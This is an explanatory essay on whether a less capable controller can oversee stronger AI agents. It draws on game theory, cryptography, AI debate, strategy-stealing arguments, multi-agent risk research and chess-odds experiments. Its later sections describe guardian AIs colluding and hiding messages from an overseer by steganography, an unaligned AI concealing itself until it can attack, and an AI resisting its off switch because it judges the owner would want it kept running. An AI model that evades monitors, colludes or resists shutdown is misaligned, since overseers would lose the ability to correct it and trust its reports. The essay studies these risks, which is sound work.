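The theorem also doesn't provide the list. Lipton and Young show that a computer could find one by guessing a list and confirming that no reply does too well against it, but each step may require a huge search. A computer that tested a billion replies a second would take about 40 trillion years to test all 2¹⁰⁰ replies. Faster methods may exist for games with a convenient structure. In general, though, a controller with little computing power could follow such a list but would have to rely on someone else to find it and confirm that it was safe.

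### Matching pennies with a limited memory

Another result that favours the weaker side is about memory. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they don't. A player who tosses a fair coin each time wins half the rounds on average, however clever the opponent is.

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studies repeated zero-sum games played by finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state sets the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The number of states limits how much the machine can remember. Ben-Porath proved that in any such game a larger automaton gains almost nothing over a smaller one unless it is exponentially larger. If the smaller automaton is large enough, an opponent with a million times as many states, or with the square of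 the number, still gets a long-run average payoff close to the value of the game played once.

To get this protection, the smaller player has to choose its automaton at random. In matching pennies, it could toss a coin 10,000 times in advance and build a machine with 10,000 states that plays those results in order, over and over. Suppose its opponent has a trillion states. Whatever state the opponent is in when the sequence starts, each of its guesses has a 50% chance of being right, and the chance that more than 55% of the 10,000 guesses are right is at most e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²². The chance that any of the trillion possible starting states does so well is less than one in a billion. The larger machine will therefore almost certainly win no more than 55% of rounds, however long the match lasts.

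An opponent with enough states can do much better. It can guess which automaton it is facing, play the winning reply until it loses a round, and then try the next possibility. Eventually it guesses correctly and never loses again. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, analyses the same game under another name. To beat every automaton with *n* states in this way, a machine needs about 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ times some fixed power of *n* is enough. The advantage doesn't appear suddenly at that size, as Neyman and Spencer (2008) found in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* that a machine with about 1.999ⁿ states can already win nearly every round.

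An opponent needs little memory to get the exponential advantage in states, because each added bit doubles the number of possible states. A memory of 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Any phone could record one full cycle of the 10,000 tosses and predict every toss after that. Ben-Porath's theorem therefore protects a player that repeats itself only if the opponent has very little memory. A controller can't count on that, so it needs to keep making new random choices.

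Like the minimax theorem, this theorem covers only the average result. Ben-Porath also deliberately sets aside how hard it is to choose a strategy. Choosing one is easy in matching pennies, where flipping a coin is enough, but the right odds in a complicated game may be very hard to find.

Limited memory can even help both players when their interests partly coincide. If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, betrayal in the last round carries no penalty. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Russell and Subramanian describe Neyman's 1985 theorem that automata can mostly cooperate if their number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A simple automaton may be unable to count to the last round, so it can't wait until then to betray its partner.

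### When unequal computing power changes the result

Equal computing power doesn't necessarily make a contest more stable. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study players who each choose a repeating pattern of moves at the start and can't react to each other. More computing power lets a player use a longer pattern. Li and Deng examine whether the players can reach an equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its pattern.

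If one player in matching pennies repeats heads-tails and the other repeats heads-tails-tails, every move in one pattern meets every move in the other exactly once over six rounds, so the patterns mix as if the players were choosing at random. Each player wins three rounds. The first player, who wins when the coins match, could win four by always showing tails, but this kind of gain shrinks towards zero as the patterns get longer. If both patterns have the same length, each move always meets the same move in the other pattern. A player who wins half the rounds or fewer can then switch to a pattern that wins every round, which gives the other player a reason to switch too.

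In this model, players with large and slightly unequal computing power can always approach an equilibrium, but players with identical power may keep changing their strategies forever. Li and Deng interpret this constant adjustment as a form of trade.

The result changes if players may use less than their full power. In matching pennies, the player with the longer pattern can shorten it to match the other's and then win every round. Some player can always gain at least a third of a point per round by switching, so no equilibrium exists. A weaker player can't match a pattern longer than it can produce, which puts it at a disadvantage it wouldn't have with a coin. But the stronger player's advantage depends on patterns being fixed and visible. A controller can avoid this disadvantage by making secret random choices, just as it can avoid the phone that records its tosses.

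### Secrets and proofs

A controller can produce an almost endless supply of apparently random choices from one short secret. A cryptographic generator turns a key, typically 256 random bits, into a long stream of numbers. Anyone with the key can reproduce the stream almost instantly. If the generator is well designed, no known method of predicting the stream without the key is much faster than trying keys one by one. A competitor that tried 10²⁴ keys a second would need about 10⁴⁵ years.

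Encryption relies on the same difference in difficulty. A cheap chip in a bank card can encrypt data that the world's largest supercomputers can't decrypt, because they would have to search for the key the chip already has. This is the clearest case of a weaker reasoner withstanding a much stronger one.

The protection depends on there being no shortcut, and for nearly all practical encryption nobody has proved that. Such a proof would also settle whether P and NP are different. The problem also has to be hard for nearly every key, not just in the worst case. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a shortcut for SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers that had survived several rounds of a US government competition. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. They succeeded through better mathematics, not more computing power,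 and a competitor that reasons better than people would be more likely to find such shortcuts.

The competitor may also get around the mathematics. Gwern's essay lists ways the US National Security Agency obtained protected information, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. It intercepted computers in the mail to plant bugs, tapped private fibre-optic cables between data centres, and stole keys. The essay also mentions a backdoor in Dual_EC, which was a standard random-number generator. If a controller had used it, its choices would have seemed unpredictable, but somebody else could have predicted them. A controller therefore needs a secure chip, secure software and trustworthy people looking after the key, as well as sound encryption.

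Formal verification, the method behind seL4, also depends on checking being easier than searching. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years and filled about 200,000 lines. A computer can check the proof mechanically by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. This doesn't require understanding why the proof works or being able to find one.

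A controller could make its competitors prove that their programs are safe, and only check the proofs itself. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the receiving computer runs it only if the proof is valid. A more intelligent author would find it easier to write a proof, but could not write a valid proof of something false. The protection depends on the checker working correctly and on the rules and the model of the computer being right. People can state precisely that a program must not read another program's memory, but they have no such definition of "does not harm anyone".

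### Can a weak judge use strong debaters?

Many questions that a controller needs to answer have no short proof it could check, but it may still be able to learn the answers by questioning a more capable system. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. He repeats this 20 times. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right all 20 times is about one in a million. So if she makes no mistakes, he can be almost certain that the colours differ.

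Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. The judge's random choices have to stay secret until the other side has answered, as with the guard and the thief.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version with two competing AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Suppose one debater claims that a million invoices add up to a certain total, which a human judge can't check directly. The debater has to split the invoices in half and give a subtotal for each half, and its opponent points to a half whose subtotal is wrong. They then split that half the same way. After 20 splits, one invoice is left, and the judge reads it. If the original total was false, an opponent that always finds a wrong half will lead the judge to an invoice whose amount the debater misstated.

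"AI safety via debate" shows that a judge who can check only simple steps could use a debate to settle any question in PSPACE, provided that both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more. The paper also reports an experiment in which the judge was a simple image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

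Perfect play is a large assumption, since it could require an exponential amount of computing. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Such an argument splits a false claim into many plausible steps so that nobody can find the false one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge which step is false.

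Two later papers reduce the work the honest debater has to do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work even if its dishonest opponent does exponentially more. The proof assumes that the question has a step-by-step solution of reasonable length that the honest debater can carry out, and that the judge is right about the few steps it examines.

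The same three researchers dealt with obfuscated arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the single false step. Under this protocol, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent uses. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates can't add up to a wrong answer about the main claim. An argument that collapses if any one of a thousand steps is slightly doubtful doesn't meet this condition.

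These theorems let the judge be much weaker than the debaters, but the controller still needs an honest debater that can argue its side well enough. In the 2025 result, that debater may need to be roughly as capable as its opponent. The debaters must also be real opponents, because if they agree to deceive the judge, neither will point to the false subtotal. The near-chance results in Engels and colleagues' simulated debates suggest that current systems are still far from what the theory describes.

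### A limit that intelligence can't remove

Some problems are impossible for any computer to solve in general, no matter how much time it has. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this fact in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) to argue that no program can reliably prevent a superintelligent AI from doing harm.

The argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm-checker, which could determine whether any program would ever harm people. To find out whether some harmless calculation ever stops, they could write a program that runs the calculation and then, if it finishes, launches a missile. This program is harmful only if the calculation stops, so the harm-checker would solve the halting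 problem. Since that is impossible, no perfect harm-checker can exist.

The proof does not depend on how intelligent the AI is compared with the controller. It applies equally to a superintelligent controller examining short programs written by schoolchildren. A more capable controller would judge more programs correctly, but no controller could judge all of them correctly, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a controller must out-think the agents it controls.

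It also applies only to a controller that must accept every harmless program and reject every harmful one. A real controller can reject any program it isn't sure about, or accept only programs written in a restricted form. For example, if every program has to stop after a billion steps, the controller can be sure that each one will stop without solving the halting problem.

The Linux operating system already does something like this. It lets users run small programs, called eBPF programs, in its most sensitive part, but first a checker tries to confirm that each program will finish and will use only the memory it is allowed to. If the checker can't confirm this, Linux refuses to run the program. The checker is far less intelligent than the programmers whose code it examines. Attackers have sometimes found bugs in it, and it also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have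 to rewrite in a form it can check.

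## What changes when there are many competing agents?

The Linux checker examines one program at a time, but a controller of many agents also has to deal with what they do together. The minimax theorem helps less with that, because it covers only two players whose interests are completely opposed.

### When the others combine

Suppose three players each choose red or blue. If all three choose the same colour, nothing happens. Otherwise, the player whose colour nobody else chose collects £1 from each of the other two. If everyone chooses by tossing a coin, they all break even on average.

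If two of the players agree that one will always choose red and the other blue, the third player has to match one of them and so loses £1 every round, however intelligent it is. The partners gain £1 a round between them.

The third player can still use the minimax theorem by treating the other two as a single opponent, but the guaranteed value is then a loss of £1 a round instead of zero. A controller can similarly work out a fixed strategy against everyone else combined, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

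The amount a coalition can take depends partly on how well its members communicate. In *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) study games in which one player faces a coalition of all the others. They distinguish three values of such a game: one for players who don't combine, one for a coalition with partial communication, and one for a coalition with full communication.

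Suppose a vault has two doors, and opening either door takes two thieves. A guard watches one door each night. If the thieves can secretly toss one coin for both of them, they always go to the same door, and half the time the guard is at the other one. If they can't share a secret, they could agree to use the same door every night, but an observant guard would soon be waiting there. If each tosses a coin alone instead, they meet at the unguarded door only a quarter of the time.

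Cutting off the thieves' private communication therefore halves the guard's losses, but only if the guard watches them and adapts. If the guard tosses a coin instead, the thieves can always use the left-hand door and succeed half the time. A fixed strategy can thus give up an advantage against several opponents that it wouldn't give up against one.

### Interests that only partly conflict

Most agents that a controller meets will be neither its allies nor its complete enemies. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) point out that the usual approach to two-player zero-sum games protects a player from exploitation but leaves out cooperation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups of AI agents into three types:

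- miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate;
- conflict, where agents with different goals end up with a result that they could have improved for some without harming others;
- collusion, where agents cooperate although people need them to compete.

In one example of miscoordination, researchers trained two versions of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over for emergency vehicles, one to the right, following American rules, and the other to the left, following Indian rules. In 40 simulations, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without this training failed twice. Each model followed a good rule, and a more intelligent driver following the same rule would also have blocked the road. A controller can prevent failures like this by announcing one rule for all the agents, which requires authority more than intelligence.

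Conflict is harder to prevent, even if every agent is aligned with its owner, because the owners may want different things. Hammond and his co-authors describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Newer models may do better, but a fishing fleet's AI that perfectly obeys its owner still has a reason to take more than its share.

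### Stealing a strategy

Having many agents can also help a controller if most of them are on its side. The best-known argument that equal ability is then enough takes its name from strategy-stealing, a method of proof in combinatorial game theory. This field studies turn-based games, like Hex, with no chance or hidden information.

The first player in Hex has a winning strategy. Hex can't end in a draw, so one of the two players must have one. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that same strategy as if they were playing second. If the strategy called for a stone where they already had one, they could place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never does any harm in Hex, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

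The proof doesn't give the winning strategy, and nobody knows it for large boards. The proof also depends on the two sides having the same options and on an extra move never hurting. In chess an extra move can hurt, because a player sometimes has only bad moves and would prefer to pass.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor applies a similar idea to games with many players. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a total of 1, and no share can be negative. Taylor considers symmetric games, in which a player's share depends on what everyone does but not on who does it.

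Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition, and each member copies the outsider's strategy, including its odds if the strategy is random. By symmetry, all 100 players can expect the same share, so the coalition gets 99% of the total on average. If the outsiders are a team of ten, the coalition divides itself into nine teams of ten that each copy the outsiders, with nine players left over, and gets at least 90%. In general, for any whole number *k* greater than 1:

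a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total

The coalition has to know the outsiders' strategy, but it doesn't have to coordinate better than they do, because each of its teams acts independently. Taylor considers this important because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it. A plan that relied on a secret known to 99 groups would probably leak.

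The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 60% of the players is sure of only half the total. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee is possible in general. A five-player version of the colour game shows why, because three players can lose to two even if everyone plays perfectly. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays £1, and the others split the money. Suppose two partners always choose opposite colours. If the other three all choose blue, they lose £3 between them. If two choose blue and one chooses red, they lose 50p between them. Two of the three can copy the partners by choosing opposite colours, but the third is then always on the more popular side and pays £1.

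In other games, a majority can take nearly everything. Taylor describes one in which the players who make the most popular choice split the prize equally. Suppose there are a million options, and the majority secretly picks one at random. An outsider then has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing the prize, no matter how well it reasons. So no general strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share.

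### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano applies Taylor's reasoning to a world in which people control 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. His strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. People can later use flexible influence, such as money or computing power, for many different ends, which is important because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

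If an unaligned AI makes money by building factories, for example, an aligned AI can build factories too and pay the profits to its owners. If 99 groups of people each do as well as the unaligned AI, together they should end up with 99% of the influence on average. Each group only has to match the AI, not out-think it. Christiano adds that a large majority can usually do better than copying, because its members can act together to stop the minority from causing harm.

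An average of 99% can still include a chance of losing everything. Suppose 100 equally matched groups, including one unaligned AI, fight until one owns everything. The unaligned AI has a 1% chance of taking the whole world, and the average is still 99%. A controller whose only goal is to come out ahead might accept those odds, but one that must avoid permanent defeat might not.

Copying also requires the people's groups to have aligned AI that is about as capable as the competitor's. With weaker AI, they might see what the competitor did without understanding why it worked. Taylor points out that they also can't always repeat the same action, because the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. If the competitor buys the lithium mine next to its factory, nobody else can buy that mine. Another group would have to copy the general method, perhaps looking for underpriced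 supplies nearby, and it isn't obvious how to work out that method from the purchase.

Equal capability helps with this problem too. A group could ask its own AI what it would do in the competitor's position, and would often get a good strategy without spying. This works less well if the competitor has kept a discovery secret.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He doesn't think it is strictly true, but considers it a good enough approximation to start from. Another commentator accepts most of the same exceptions and concludes that the assumption is more or less entirely false. They disagree partly about whether people can fix the failures one at a time.

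### When alignment costs too much

Christiano considers alignment itself the most important point of failure. If people know how to build very capable AI but can't choose its goals, building one is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share the goals it ends up with. Other people can build the same AI, but they won't get the same benefit from it.

A milder version of the problem is that aligned AI might work but be slower or more expensive, perhaps because people have to approve its decisions. The size of this handicap matters less than whether it compounds. If each of the 99 groups gets 90% as much from its resources as the unaligned AI does, but only once, together they still end up with 98.9% of the total. But if their resources grow by 10% a year and the unaligned AI's grow by 20%, the AI will have as much as all of them combined after about 53 years.

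People also want things other than influence. If the AI invests everything while people invest a tenth and spend the rest on living well, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss and suggests that the majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. If the majority grows more slowly than the AI, it can respond in a similar way, by limiting the AI's growth while the AI is still small. People have to notice the difference early, but they don't need an AI that grows just as fast.

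### Values that are easier to pursue

In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith asks whether good values could lose even if alignment involved no trade-offs. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't need to be a good fighter, because the guard does the fighting in service of the parent's values. Likewise, people who can't compete with AI as workers might still get what they want if AI competes on their behalf.

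Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is a negative-sum contest, such as an arms race, which leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. Coordination can solve this, at least in principle, because every side would prefer to stop. The second is a contest in which one side's values give it an advantage and make it happy to continue, so coordination doesn't help.

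His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When it reaches a new galaxy, it might burn most of what it finds to travel 1% faster to the next one. An AI that wanted to make paperclips wouldn't do this, because it would need the galaxy's resources for paperclips. People could copy the locusts' strategy and keep up with them, but they wouldn't gain flexible influence, because they would have nothing left to use for their own purposes.

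Carlsmith also mentions milder advantages. An agent might be willing to lie when good agents aren't, save money by not caring whether its successors share its values, or act before a more careful agent has finished thinking. A controller can't remove these advantages just by reasoning better, though it may be able to compensate for them.

A reader of the talk replied that defenders would probably have the advantage in space, with a chance of perhaps 80%, so leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is less confident about wars between galaxies, and he thinks the best futures would need a lot of control over competition, including measures to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. Such control also frightens him, because it could turn into totalitarian rule or end learning and experiment. Early prevention has an advantage for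 the controller, which needs to overpower only a few young locusts and never has to race against mature ones.

### Threats that only one side can make

Some strategies don't help agents who hold most of the resources. Suppose agents with 1% of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The agents with the other 99% gain nothing by making the same threat, because they already have more than half and would lose it all if they carried the threat out. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but says he can imagine it being a big deal.

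People are also more fragile than software in some ways. An engineered plague could kill them without harming an AI, so an unaligned AI could threaten to release one, and an aligned AI couldn't make an equivalent threat. Christiano notes that the asymmetry may sometimes favour people, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure. A competitor might also attack through persuasion. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, a competitor can redirect it by changing what the owner wants. People could avoid this by talking only in tightly controlled settings, but most wouldn't want to live that way.

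The majority could commit in advance never to give in to threats. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can use commitments both to threaten and to defend against threats. If the victims will never give in, an agent that wants something from them has no reason to threaten them. But refusing to give in doesn't protect anyone from an agent that is willing to carry out its threat anyway, or that attacks without warning.

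Another objection to Christiano's argument is that an unaligned AI could hide until it was ready to kill everyone, so the majority wouldn't know it had an opponent. Aligned AI of equal ability might think of the same attack, but copying it wouldn't help. It would have to find the weapon or protect the targets, and then searching for hidden flaws is as hard as it is against a single opponent. The strategy-stealing argument therefore applies better to competition for resources than to surprise attacks.

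### Can a correctable AI compete?

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised a different objection. A corrigible AI accepts correction from people, including being switched off. Dai argued that an AI that respects people's wishes will also respect their mistakes, which a competitor with its own goals will exploit. People may also be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Corrigibility makes an AI safer for its owners, but it could also cause them to lose to competitors.

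Suppose a company owner tells an AI to start an airline because she has heard that airlines are profitable. If the AI does exactly as she says, it may lose her money to a rival AI that has chosen a better business. Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of it. The AI would work out the details, and its training would use help from even more capable AI to judge which resources were worth having. The owner would need to know only that she could still use the results and correct the AI.

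This makes the AI more competitive, but it could also lead the AI to resist being switched off. Christiano says that the AI should follow what the owner would want if she thought carefully, which may differ from what she says. In the discussion that followed, a critic asked what happens if she reaches for the off switch and the AI decides that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. If it resists, it is no longer corrigible in the original sense. Christiano answered that an AI that understands people well enough should be right on average in such judgements. That answer relies on trusting the AI's understanding, and people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the AI has misunderstood them.

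A compromise is to let the AI act freely on decisions that people can reverse and make it wait for approval on the rest. For example, the company's AI could change ticket prices by itself but would need approval to sell the company. Waiting for approval would still be a disadvantage in a contest decided by fast, irreversible actions.

### Guardians that watch one another

Many people who control capable AI won't want to trust a single guardian, especially if they can't be sure it shares their goals. They could use several guardians and have each one report on the others. In the best case, each guardian can then be less capable.

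Several mediocre guardians can together catch as many rogue plans as one excellent guardian. If ten guardians watch independently, each has a 50% chance of noticing a rogue agent's plan, and one report is enough to stop it, all ten will miss the plan only about once in 1,000 times. But more guardians also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a harmless plan 1% of the time, ten guardians will stop nearly 10% of harmless plans unless somebody checks the reports.

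Rivalry can also protect people from the guardians. Suppose 20 guardians could profit by secretly diverting money, and each has a 10% chance of reporting the scheme, perhaps because its owners have promised it a reward. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is only 12%. People then only have to check the informer's evidence rather than discover the scheme themselves, so they can be weaker reasoners than every guardian.

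A balance of power works similarly when guardians have to use force. If three guardians hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the available power, the two smaller ones can together stop the largest, even though neither matches it alone. But the balance disappears if the largest grows beyond 50%, or if one of the others joins it.

People would have to limit this rivalry, because guardians that are too hostile might start a war. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that tested five language models by having them control eight simulated nations. All five escalated in some way, even when they had peaceful alternatives. A sensible design would reward guardians for exposing one another but give them few ways to attack one another.

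### When guardians collude

The calculations for ten and 20 guardians are correct only if the guardians act independently. If they are all copies of one model with the same blind spot, ten guardians will miss the plan half the time, as often as a single guardian would. And if the 20 guardians all reach the same decision about the secret scheme, it stays secret 90% of the time instead of 12%.

Copies might also collude without communicating. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument about the prisoner's dilemma that some decision theorists support. A player who faces a near-copy of itself can expect the other to make the same choice, so it does better by cooperating. This would be welcome between two agents that might otherwise fight, but it gives two guardians a reason to keep quiet about each other's misbehaviour, because each can expect the other to do the same. Replacing guardians with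 more capable ones could weaken the protection, because they may be better at this reasoning.

Even simple programs seem able to learn to collude. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software to set prices. Research cited by Hammond et al. found that after stations adopted the software, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The research strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high, although their owners may never have asked for this.

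Guardians that need to agree on a plan can hide messages in ordinary text, which is called steganography. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which one model had to send another a secret message while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much weaker GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. Success rates rose significantly when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are old, and the upward trend suggests that newer ones would do better. An overseer therefore can't count on catching hidden messages just by being as capable as the sender, particularly if the sender and receiver come from the same developer.

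Collusion is a serious problem for AI safety because several supervision methods, including debate, rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other. Possible countermeasures include building guardians from different models, keeping them from communicating, and rewording their messages to remove hidden codes. Hammond and colleagues mention rewording but note that watermarks, a closely related kind of hidden signal, survive it surprisingly well.

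These measures also have drawbacks. For example, guardians that can't communicate can't warn each other about an attack. Adding one guardian from a different developer may provide more protection than adding a dozen copies of an existing one, as long as it is capable enough to understand what the others are doing.

### Competing for scarce resources

Agents can cause trouble together without colluding or fighting. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points for cars. The resource's capacity ranged from one to six agents, and it was overloaded if more agents tried to use it than it could serve. An agent scored a point for using the resource when there was enough room or for holding back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

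Johnson compared five kinds of population, from the simplest to the most sophisticated. In the simplest, each agent tossed a weighted coin. From the third kind up, the agents contained small language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each model saw how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. The agent then tended either to follow the prediction or to do the opposite. The table ranks the populations by how often they overloaded a very scarce resource:

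| Population | Rank when the resource was very scarce (1 = fewest overloads) |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses with suitable odds | 1 |
| Identical models that learn from experience | 5 |
| Different models that don't learn | 2 |
| Different models that learn | 4 |
| Different models that learn and form groups | 3 |

The result depended mainly on the capacity-to-population ratio, which is the number of agents the resource can serve divided by the number that want it. Below about 0.5, the coin tosses caused the fewest overloads. Above about 0.6, the two most sophisticated populations did best, with almost no overloads. The crossover stayed near 0.5 when Johnson increased the population to 11 and 15 agents.

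In the most sophisticated population, the agents usually settled into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. A group of three overloads a resource with room for two, but not one with room for four. Grouping still prevented some overloads under scarcity, because without it even more agents could move together. With 15 agents, grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and increased them by 8.9 points at 0.67.

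Johnson also found that some agents did very well while the system failed. When there was room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, but the agents that followed their models' predictions won 84.2% of rounds. Most of those wins must have come from staying away from the resource, because agents could win by using it in at most 8.5% of rounds.

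The study is weaker evidence against intelligence than its title suggests. Johnson set the odds of the coin tosses equal to the ratio of capacity to population, so the simple agents benefited from two numbers that the others were never told. Their success shows the value of a good fixed strategy chosen by someone who knew the situation. Even so, with seven agents and room for two, that strategy overloads the resource about 32% of the time, whereas a rota that admitted two agents at a time would never do so. Johnson's more sophisticated agents also differ more in whether they learn and form groups than in how well they reason.

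Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models and told them both numbers. With four agents and room for two, the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8%, and choosing by coin toss would have done so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models reason alike and so tend to make the same choice at the same time. But they warn that the two groups of runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities they gave the agents. For example, in their games with three agents and room for one, cautious agents caused overloads in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%.

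Newer models may coordinate better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026) compares models' results with a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the equilibrium in nearly all of the two-player games, and Gemini reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. Among the smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, size didn't predict performance. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the games with larger teams because of the cost, so it is still unclear how well either would share a scarce resource with many others.

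A controller's own guardians could have the same problem. If ten equally clever guardians all notice the same alarm and all investigate it, they leave everything else unprotected. A duty rota drawn up in advance would prevent this without making any of them cleverer.

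## Can resources, position or easier defence make up for weaker reasoning?

A controller that reasons less well than its competitors may still have more computers, money, people and time. Chess players have long measured what such advantages are worth by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts the game with one or more pieces missing. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, If Anyone Builds It's companion page to a book on AI risk, uses odds to explain that being smarter at chess means being able to win with fewer resources.

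### An amateur with an extra queen

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes games that its author, an amateur rated about 1100, played against Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. Stockfish played at full strength but with some of its pieces missing. With equal pieces, the Elo formula predicts that a player so far behind will win about one game in 1.3 million.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Usual value in pawns | Amateur's results |
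|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | Lost every game |
| Rook | 5 | One win in about 50 games |
| Two bishops | 6 | Two wins and two losses |
| Queen | 9 | Lost only one game in ten |

On these small samples, two bishops roughly cancelled a gap of 2,450 Elo points.

The amateur tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. With an extra queen, the amateur began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides then lost all their bishops and knights, the material would be 27 points to 18, a lead of 50%. Stockfish would also have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

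The rook helped much less than the two bishops, although by standard piece values it is worth only one pawn less. A rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late. Until then, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time the rook was free, most of the lead had gone. A controller's reserves could similarly be of little use if they take longer to deploy than the contest lasts.

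A controller also needs some skill to use extra resources. As a child, the author often lost at chess to a strong player who had given up his queen, because a beginner soon loses the extra piece. The experiment therefore supports using resources to make up for weaker reasoning in a controller that is competent but well behind, not in one that barely understands the game.

### Engines that expect mistakes

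Stockfish is bad at playing from behind. It looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, but without a queen every move loses to such an opponent, so its search gives little basis for choosing the moves that people find hardest to answer. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* suggested that this explains the amateur's success, and that engines built to exploit human errors do extremely well without a queen.

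Volunteers have built engines of this kind from Leela Chess Zero, a free program about as strong as Stockfish. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, describes the project in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In the training games, a Leela network with a piece missing plays against a network that imitates people. The Leela network learns how to play a piece down and how people tend to reply, so it can search for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

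Hikaru Nakamura is one of the world's best players of blitz chess, in which each side has only a few minutes. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura lost a blitz match 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and another 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew a match at an even faster speed when it started without its queen.

People do better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where the human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela played 31 games without a rook against opponents with an average rating of 2166, well above that of most club players. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

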